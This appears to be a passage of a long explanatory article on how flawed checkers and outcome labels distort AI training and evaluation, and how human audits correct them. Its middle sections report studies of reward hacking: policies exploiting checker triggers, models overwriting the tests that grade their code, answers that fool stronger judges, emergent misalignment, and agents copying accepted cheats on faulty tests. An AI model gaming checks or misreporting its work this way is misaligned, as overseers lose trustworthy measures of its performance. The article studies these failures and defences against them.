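The objection is stronger when reasonable targets lead to different results. The manufacturer could defend predicting costs because one aim of the care programme was to save money. Avoidable costs and chronic conditions were also reasonable choices, but the share of Black patients in the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% across the three labels. More data can show the effects of each choice, but people still have to decide whether the programme's main purpose is to save money or to treat the sickest patients.

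An outcome label can make a value judgement look like a technical detail. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes a common assumption that a system trained to predict facts is suitable for supporting judgements about what people ought to do. Courts, for example, use predictions of reoffending when they decide on bail and sentences. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, because that is not a factual question.

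## What happens when systems are selected or trained on the labels

A measure that predicts a target well can stop predicting it once people act on the measure. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing these beats would save lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying, and 3.6 times the risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with patients on the placebo.

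The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but deaths rose. The extra beats were a real warning sign in untreated patients, but suppressing them didn't remove the danger. Drugs of this kind can also cause abnormal rhythms, according to *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation*. More records of untreated patients would not have revealed the problem, because none of those patients had taken the drugs.

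### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe four versions of the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished:

- In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the target, so the items with the highest scores are partly good and partly lucky. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a tall team but probably not the best one.
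- In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the target among ordinary items but not among extreme ones. A two-page answer may be better than a two-line answer, but a 200-page answer is unlikely to be better still.
- In causal Goodhart, the measure and the target go together without one causing the other, so changing the measure doesn't change the target.
- In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure on purpose.

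CAST is closest to causal Goodhart, although that alone would have left the death rate unchanged. The drugs' side effects made it worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the target. Harm is more likely when this distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. The highest-scoring items are then mostly the ones with the largest gaps.

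### Resampling until a checker accepts

A simple way to act on a checker's labels is to let a model keep attempting a task until the checker accepts an attempt, and then submit that one. If p is the share of attempts that are correct, the share of accepted answers that are right is

(1 − FNR) × p / ((1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted attempts are correct. If only 1% of attempts are correct, it accepts 10 correct ones and about 50 wrong ones, so 17% of accepted attempts are correct.

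The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. On a given task, an answer that the checker accepts on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be right than one it accepts on the first. A larger budget only reduces the risk of ending with no accepted answer at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a right answer within N attempts as

ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

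where the ceiling is the accuracy from the first formula and s is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. With 10% correct attempts, this chance is 55% after 10 attempts and 69% after 50. By then, the chance that at least one of the attempts is right has reached 99.5%.

Across a set of tasks, accepted answers can become less accurate as the number of attempts allowed per task grows. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct on half the tasks and 1% on the other half. Among answers that the checker accepts on the first attempt, 54% are right, because most of them come from the easier tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task gets an accepted answer, so half of the accepted answers come from the harder tasks and only 43% of the total are right.

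Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models resample until a program passed a benchmark's original tests, then graded it with a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed on later attempts were wrong more often, because the models had already solved the easy tasks. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing power were free.

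Weaker models also had more wrong programs among those that passed. Some could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. The formula predicts much the same pattern without this explanation, since a lower success rate is enough to bring 69% down to 17%. Iyengar measured the false-positive rate itself and found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler. However, stronger models write fewer wrong programs.

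Raising the accuracy ceiling requires a stricter checker. If a detector gives scores instead of verdicts, the system can accept only answers with very high scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that accuracy then depends on how much more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get a top score. If that ratio is R and the fraction of attempts that are correct is p, accuracy approaches Rp / (Rp + 1 − p). When 10% of attempts are correct, a ratio of 20 gives 69% accuracy and a ratio of 100 gives 92%. Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts approaches the same limit.

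A small trial reveals little about this limit, because the result with few attempts depends on how the detector treats ordinary answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that two detectors can perform almost identically up to any chosen number of attempts and then diverge, with one approaching perfect accuracy and the other approaching zero. In one of their experiments on a grade-school mathematics question, several detectors did about equally well when picking from up to three answers but diverged when given more.

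They also prove that as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero, the best policy for a pass/fail reward gives the same answers as resampling until the checker accepts. This seems to conflict with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which random errors slow learning but don't stop the policy from eliminating wrong answers.

The two results differ in whether the checker can change its verdict on the same answer. In resampling, a wrong answer gets through if the checker accepts it once by chance. In training, the policy gives similar answers many times, so random errors average out and wrong answers become rarer. But a wrong answer that the checker always accepts gets the same reward as a right one.

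### Training with deliberate errors

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by introducing them into a perfect checker for decimal addition and subtraction problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the right answers, so the researchers always knew the policy's true accuracy.

They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with groups of four answers. The problems were hard enough that both models started at about 20% correct. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

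| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
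| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, true accuracy rises more slowly but ends up in roughly the same place, although OLMo with random false negatives was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls well below the level a perfect checker would give. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, here to almost zero.

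The plateaus happen because the policy learns to satisfy the checker before it has learned the task. With the checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. After that, every answer in nearly every group passed, so those groups gave no training signal. The policy may still have been able to do better. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the one trained with a perfect checker.

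The same three patterns appeared when the researchers repeated the main experiments with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

In principle, a policy could exploit either keyword by adding it to an otherwise correct solution. The models more or less did this with "Certainly", beginning their answers with the word and then doing the arithmetic, mostly correctly.

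When the keyword was "python", the models learned the behaviour that usually comes with the word, writing what looked like a Python program followed by an invented output. In one example, the answer was −33.05 when it should have been 79.637. Training rewarded these answers as much as correct ones, so the models stopped doing the arithmetic. Once every answer contained the keyword, every answer passed and earned the same reward, so further training could not bring the arithmetic back.

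Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t, the feature that makes the checker accept an answer:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A\* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. C(t) is positive if answers containing the trigger are better than the rest of their group, and negative if they are worse. The researchers measured C(t) before training for many three-word phrases, then trained a separate model with each of 51 phrases as the trigger. Four of the 51 show the range of results.

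| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "to the result" appears in worked calculations, as in "add 740.756 to the result", so rewarding it also rewards doing the arithmetic. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less common. True rewards made it rarer before the policy could learn to rely on it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

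The checker's initial error rate doesn't distinguish these cases. A checker that accepts "to the result" and one that accepts "reason step by" make mistakes about equally often before training, but training with one leads to 68% accuracy and with the other to 2%.

A second experiment, using approximate answers, supports the same conclusion. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. When the checker accepts errors on both sides, the policy's answers stay centered on the true value, while a one-sided range probably trains it to overestimate or underestimate.

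The effect also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during training, so the error that made the other two models collapse did it no harm. The effect depends on how reliably the trigger works, too. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the error at all.

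These results come from one simple task with errors the researchers designed. Real checkers may have several flaws at once, and calculating the conditional advantage of a flaw requires knowing what the flaw is and which answers are actually correct.

### Errors that a policy can't trigger

A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false negative. In the most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the program misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a checker rejects everything on one subject, the policy can't earn a reward there and learns nothing about it.

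Wrong answer keys are different because each one rewards a particular wrong answer to a particular question, and no single phrase or format earns a reward on all of them. For Zhu and Kang's keys, which came from the model's own mistakes, Gupta and Joshi report that the average loss across five mathematics tests grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the 85 points Qwen lost to the "python" error, even though the checker in that case was still right about every answer that didn't contain the word.

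Average accuracy understates the damage from training on wrong answer keys. When Zhu and Kang's models had several attempts at each problem, they solved fewer problems than before training, so the wrong keys had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

### Learned reward models and real checkers

Concern about exploitable rewards predates training on checked outcomes. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly used learned reward models, which predict human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the score from such a model, the proxy, with a separate "gold" score that stood in for the target. Stroebl and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that optimising against the proxy can worsen true performance.

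Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and a policy trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no more informative. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

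Many developers hoped to avoid the problem by using answer checks and test suites instead of learned reward models. Gupta and Joshi collect several cases in which policies exploited checkers that nobody had sabotaged:

- One language-model judge had a weakness for stock phrases that introduce an explanation. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase.
- With another judge, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing at all.
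- A process reward model that supplied the reward for whole solutions reduced a small policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%.
- A program that graded logic puzzles tested only whether the predicted labels were right. One model responded by listing labels, instead of working out the rule behind them, on up to 74% of hard puzzles.

The checker for the logic puzzles was an ordinary program that always gave the same answer the same verdict, so its fault was proxy mismatch rather than label noise. A policy can exploit proxy mismatch as easily as label noise.

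Policies don't find every flaw in the grader. In one project, researchers gave a judge eight biases, and policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. In another project, eight models were able to overwrite the tests that graded their code, but only two learned to do so.

Examples of exploits in the training data make it easier for models to discover them. Before reinforcement learning, the same project trained six models on solutions written by another model, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The true performance of the two models that had found the exploit without examples plateaued but did not collapse.

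A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers partly predicts how well training against it will work. In one comparison, judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than it started, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But another policy learned to exploit a process reward model that had resisted deliberate attacks before training. Training samples millions of answers and reinforces those that score well, so it can find flaws that a limited number of attacks miss.

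### Does reward hacking lead to other misbehaviour?

A policy that learns to exploit one checker might also misbehave in other ways. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious advice and say that humans should be enslaved, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. According to a follow-up paper, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their study combined coding environments from the company's real training runs with training on synthetic documents, and found strong and consistent emergent misalignment. The follow-up used reinforcement learning alone and found much less. Its model learned to hack rewards in some situations and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments. Otherwise it hardly changed,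 except that it sought reward when that was fairly easy.

The synthetic documents may explain why the two projects' results differ, though other differences between the projects could matter too. Reward hacking can apparently lead to much broader misbehaviour, but it doesn't always.

Exploits can also spread between AI agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions were not to special-case or bypass the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

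Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained an accepted cheat. An accepted cheat is a false positive, so here a single labelling error changed the behaviour of nearly every agent that saw it.

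Correcting the label only partly reduced cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer correctly rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label partly as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating.

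The evidence for lasting effects is weaker. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

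The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that agents could pass only by cheating, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Whether training on accepted cheats would have a lasting effect is an open question.

### Defences

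Most proposed defences against exploitable false positives have had little testing during reinforcement learning, where they matter most. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried one in that setting, each with one task or a few models. The table includes some of these defences, along with others that researchers have tested only in other ways.

| Defence | Tested during training? | Result | Main gap in the evidence |
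|---|---|---|---|
| Using a trusted checker for some steps | Yes | Turned plateaus into delays and, when used often, prevented collapse | One arithmetic task with a perfect checker |
| Retraining a judge on known exploits | Yes | Prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives | New exploits still fooled the judge |
| Training a judge to reject unfinished answers | No | Cut acceptance of known exploits to 0.1% | No policy has trained against it |
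| Adding a stricter check to logic puzzles | Yes | Kept the reward close to true performance | Works only for that kind of task |
| Reducing the reward when a model's internal activity resembles a known shortcut | Yes | Cut exploits from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts | One type of exploit |
| Closing loopholes in graders for AI agents | No | Cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% | Tested only in evaluation |
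| Limiting the number of attempts | No | Avoided many wrong programs | Applies to selection only |

Egashira and colleagues used the trusted checker for some training steps and the flawed one for the rest. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the trusted checker once every ten steps restored most of the improvement. For the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required using the trusted checker every second step.

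The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker then passed everything, so its steps did no more harm and the policy learned only from the trusted steps. This makes the method useful when a good checker is too expensive to run all the time, but the flawed checker contributes little once the policy has found the trigger.

It also assumes that the trusted checker can't be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies were trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality, so anyone relying on that judge's scores would have seen only success.

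The evidence on hardening a judge is better and comes from real checkers. Researchers searched for phrases that a judge wrongly accepted, then retrained it to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. But a second search found new phrases that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The policies in this experiment didn't find those phrases, though a stronger policy or a longer run might.

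Limits on optimisation have the least direct support. A KL penalty makes the checker's measured error rates more likely to hold throughout training, but it also limits real improvement. The one regularisation method in Gupta and Joshi's table of defences has been tested only against random label errors. Early stopping is another option, but the right time to stop varies widely. Egashira and colleagues' policies were exploiting one error almost constantly by step 50, while some judge biases went unexploited for more than 400 steps. The flawed checker's reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising or stays high while true performance falls.

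## Checking outcome labels against a small set of human labels

When a policy's reward rises, a team can check whether quality rose too by asking people to judge a random sample of the outputs. The team can keep using the outcome labels, because a few hundred human labels are enough to estimate their average error and correct the average outcome label over thousands of items.

### Correcting an average

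Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to do this. Suppose N items have outcome labels, and people also judge n of them, chosen at random. Then

corrected average = mean(outcome label, all N items) + mean(human label − outcome label, n audited items)

For example, a policy writes 10,000 code changes, and 62% of them pass their tests. Reviewers judge 300 of the changes, with these results:

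| | Reviewers judge it good | Reviewers judge it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 45% | 17% |
| Fails the tests | 2% | 36% |

The 17% that pass but are bad lower the estimate, and the 2% that fail but are good raise it. The average difference is −15 points, so the corrected success rate is 47%.

The calculation corrects for both label noise, such as a bug that the tests missed, and proxy mismatch, such as a change that no maintainer could read. It can only correct for problems that the reviewers recognise. It assumes nothing about how the checker works, but it requires that the audited items are a random sample of the items in question and that nobody used their human labels to build the checker. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

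The 95% margin of error for these 10,000 changes is about

1.96 × √(s<sup>2</sup> / n)

where s<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the differences between the human and outcome labels. Here s<sup>2</sup> is 0.19 − 0.15<sup>2</sup>, or 0.1675, which gives a margin of 4.6 points. (For future changes by the same policy, a small extra term for the sampling of the 10,000 raises it to 4.7.) The 300 human labels alone would give 47% with a margin of 5.6 points.

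Ten thousand test results therefore narrowed the margin by one point, about as much as 146 more human labels would have. They help only by correcting for chance differences between the pass rate of the audited changes and the overall pass rate. If 66% of the audited changes had happened to pass, with the same rates of disagreement, the human labels alone would have given a success rate of 51%, while the corrected estimate would still have been 47%. The test results can't correct for chance variation in how often the reviewers and the tests disagree on the audited changes.

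Without an audit, the team would have reported 62% with a margin of error of one point. Most of the benefit comes from discovering the 15-point error, which can be found using the human labels alone.

### How much human labelling this can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the savings have a ceiling. Even with unlimited outcome labels, n human labels can be worth at most

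n / (1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and outcome labels. In the example ρ<sup>2</sup> is 0.43, so the 300 labels can do the work of at most 525. A refined version of the method nearly reaches this limit by giving the outcome labels a weight of about 0.67 instead of 1, which reduces the margin to 4.3 points.

The researchers then consider a language model that judges another model's answers. If the judge's verdicts match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ<sup>2</sup> can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels.

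Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right 90% of the time. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model does, so its rejections don't reliably identify the model's mistakes. If half of the judge's mistakes are false positives and half are false negatives, ρ<sup>2</sup> is 0.20, and the judge saves a fifth of the human labels. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't save any labels.

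Both limits apply to yes/no labels, simple random sampling, and methods that give an unbiased estimate without modelling how the checker behaves on particular items. The factor-of-two limit also depends on the condition about accuracy, which the code example doesn't meet because the tests agree with reviewers on 81% of changes and only 47% of the changes are good. Savings in human labels can exceed a factor of two when checking a task is much easier than doing it, or when a strong judge grades a much weaker model. Only the second case produced such savings in Dorner and colleagues' main experiments with yes/no verdicts. Those experiments used models from 2024, but newer models face the same limit when they judge models at least as good as themselves.

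Savings can be much smaller than the limit. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used automatic scores to help compare translation systems. On three datasets from 2022, the best automatic score saved between 9% and 16% of the human labels. One score for English–German translation had a correlation of 0.97 with human judgement on system averages, yet it saved only 13.6%. The savings depend on how well a score predicts which system translated a given sentence better, and a score can do this poorly even if it ranks whole systems well.

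Skipping the human labels is still a bad idea. When Gao and colleagues used one language-model judge's scores without correction, their 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. However, the standard significance test could be overconfident in simulations with very few human labels.

### Choosing what to audit

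When reviewing time is limited, checking the items that look suspicious is an efficient way to find wrong labels, but the error rate among them is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest of the data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that wrong labels are especially common among pictures a model gets wrong and coding tasks it never solves.

A team should start with a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate and can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. It can then target the kinds it found, as long as it records each item's chance of selection. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 items, and reviewers find errors in 120 of 200 flagged items and 10 of 100 unflagged ones. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 43%, but weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 items gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10%, or 15%.

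*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies this idea to model updates. It collects human labels only where the old and new models disagree, and a judge model can direct reviewers to the most suspicious disagreements. Every disagreement has a minimum chance of review, so a bad judge wastes labels but can't make the conclusion invalid.

But careful targeting helps little if bias in the underlying scores is left uncorrected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes an experiment that used a language model's comparisons to find the best items. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Modelling the judge's bias instead raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

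The audit also needs to cover items that the checker rejected. In the code example, a team that reviewed only passing changes would learn that 27% of them are bad but would miss the good changes that fail. There are about 200 of these, 2% of the total, and a policy in training would learn to avoid writing changes like them. If the team already has a rough idea of the error rates, it can also choose how many changes to review from each group. Reviewing 230 passing changes and 70 failing ones, each chosen at random, would reduce the margin of error from 4.6 to about 4.1 points, because reviewers and tests disagree more often about the passing ones.

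Reviewers shouldn't see the outcome label or know which model wrote the change, since either may make them less inclined to look for faults. They also need a way to mark cases that the criteria don't settle. *NL-PAC* (2026) cites research showing that when a rating question has several valid readings, forcing people to choose one answer biases the comparison between their labels and a judge's.

An overall correction can also hide large differences between kinds of item. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge is more reliable on some parts of a dataset than on others, and allows for separate error rates in each part. But splitting the audit leaves fewer labels for each part. If the 300 audited changes came equally from six projects, each project would have 50 labels and a margin of error of about 11 points. That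 is precise enough to identify a project where the tests are nearly useless, but not to rank the projects.

### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

An audit also gives the checker's error rates. In the code example, the tests pass 32% of the bad changes and fail 4% of the good ones. A team can use these rates to adjust a decision rule, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for safety thresholds. For example, if a judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of sound answers, a limit of 5% real failures becomes a limit of 14% flagged answers.

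Measuring these rates once and applying them to every later model would save a lot of work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using two language models to judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows its apparent lead.

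| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered correction, separate audit for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so anyone relying on it would have confidently chosen the wrong model. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. With Mistral as judge, the Youden index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this index, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the rates.

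Using separate audits gave the right direction but overstated the lead, and with Mistral as judge the interval still missed the true value. Comparing the error rates beforehand would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the judges' error rates for the two models weren't clearly different and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Fiedler recommends publishing the error rates for each model and making weaker claims when J is low.

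A policy in training is effectively a new model every few hundred steps, and it may also be learning to exploit the checker. Suppose the pass rate in the code example later rises from 62% to 85%. With the old correction of −15 points, the success rate appears to have risen from 47% to 70%. But if, in a new audit, 42% of all changes are bad but pass and 2% are good but fail, the true rate is 45%, and training has made the policy slightly worse.

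### Training on many noisy labels and a few clean ones

Human labels from an audit can also help train a detector. Training requires knowing which kinds of item the checker gets wrong, while correcting an average takes only one number. The kinds of item matter because errors that depend on the item tend to do more damage than random ones, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found for hallucination detectors in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*.

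Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small clean set to estimate separate error rates for every item. The method has three steps:

1. A network predicts each noisy item's false-positive and false-negative rates from its content. The method then adjusts the item's label with the same backward correction that El Mansouri and colleagues applied to rewards.
2. Training changes the predicted rates until the noisy items, with their adjusted labels, resemble the clean items as closely as possible. The measure of resemblance is the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to move one set of points onto the other. Moving a point costs more if the items differ in content or in label.
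3. A reward model trains on all the noisy items, with a loss corrected for the predicted rates.

The loss correction is the one from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, except that the error rates vary between items.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets of rated AI responses. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that depended on the item. The table shows R<sup>2</sup> on clean test labels, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

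| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM (best rival without clean labels) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (best rival with clean labels) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rates vary made a large difference. The clean labels seem to have mattered less, since SelectiveRM achieved at least three-quarters of CleanRM's improvement without them.

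Pan and colleagues also trained policies on the resulting reward models. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 79.4% of the time when trained with CleanRM, 74.9% with TrainRef and 66.5% with the uncorrected labels. Another language model graded the answers and counted any refusal as safe, so the score doesn't measure whether the policy also became less helpful. Training lasted only 20 steps, which may be too few for a policy to find flaws in the reward model.

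These experiments are better evidence about label noise than about proxy mismatch. The "clean" labels are the original ones, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so any difference between them and what people want is in both the training and test labels. In principle, the method could also correct mismatch, because a checker that favours long answers produces the same pattern of errors whether the cause is a bug or a badly chosen outcome. That would require clean labels that measure the target and include enough examples of each kind of error. Five per cent of HelpSteer is already about 1,800 labels, six times as many as in the code example's audit.

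The comparison also leaves out a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. This is a serious omission, because *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that on most of its text datasets, training directly on the clean examples did better than elaborate methods for noisy labels once there were more than ten clean examples per category. The elaborate methods could also barely match training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones. A team with a few hundred human labels should try both simple approaches before anything more complicated.

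### Why the validation labels have to be human

Developers choose between detectors and decide when to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-out labels. Pan and colleagues used noisy held-out labels and still got good results on clean ones. This can work when the label errors don't favour one detector over another, but proxy mismatch often favours one.

Suppose one detector for code changes predicts test results perfectly and another predicts reviewers' verdicts perfectly. On held-out test results, the first scores 100% and the second 81%, so the developer chooses the first, even though it would score 81% on human labels and the second would score 100%.

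*Weaker Than You Think* reports that, without clean labels for validation, all the noisy-label methods it tested did about as well as the noisy labels themselves, or worse.

The human labels used for training, validation and the final estimate of quality must not overlap, so a small audit has to be split into even smaller sets. If only 100 of the 300 labels remain for the final estimate, the margin of error grows from 4.6 to about 8 percentage points.

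### When people can't judge the items

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. If reviewers make the same mistake as the checker, the difference between their labels is zero and the correction misses it. Suppose another 5% of the code changes have a security flaw that neither the tests nor the reviewers notice. The true success rate is 42%, but the corrected estimate is still 47%, and a larger audit would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. This is the most serious objection to relying on an audit, and it becomes stronger as AI systems do work that fewer people can check.

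Using better reviewers and giving them more time reduces mistakes due to haste or lack of knowledge, but it takes many hours of expert time. If each change takes an expert half an hour, 300 changes take 150 hours, and repeating the audit at ten points in training takes 1,500. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate AI systems on executive decisions, notes that a different group of experts would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. Chen and colleagues collected up to six human labels per item for their hallucination benchmark, but they warn that even the most vigilant annotator can miss a subtle error in a long document. The longest reference text in their data has about 94,000 characters.

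Another option is to have AI models help the reviewers. A model can read far more than a person and can sometimes supply evidence that is easier to check than the original item, such as a short script that makes a faulty program fail. But reviewers who see only the faults a model reports will miss any that it missed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared the joint verdict of two AI judges with the labels of a person who worked without seeing theirs. Of the wrong labels that the person found, the judges caught about two-thirds in most of one image benchmark and almost none in another. Assistance that works well on one kind of item may therefore fail on another, and a team can find this out only by having people review some items unaided.

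A team can partly measure how often reviewers miss faults by planting known ones among the audited items. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted bugs, they probably miss at least a quarter of similar real ones. The test is less informative about subtle faults, because people can only plant bugs they can think of.

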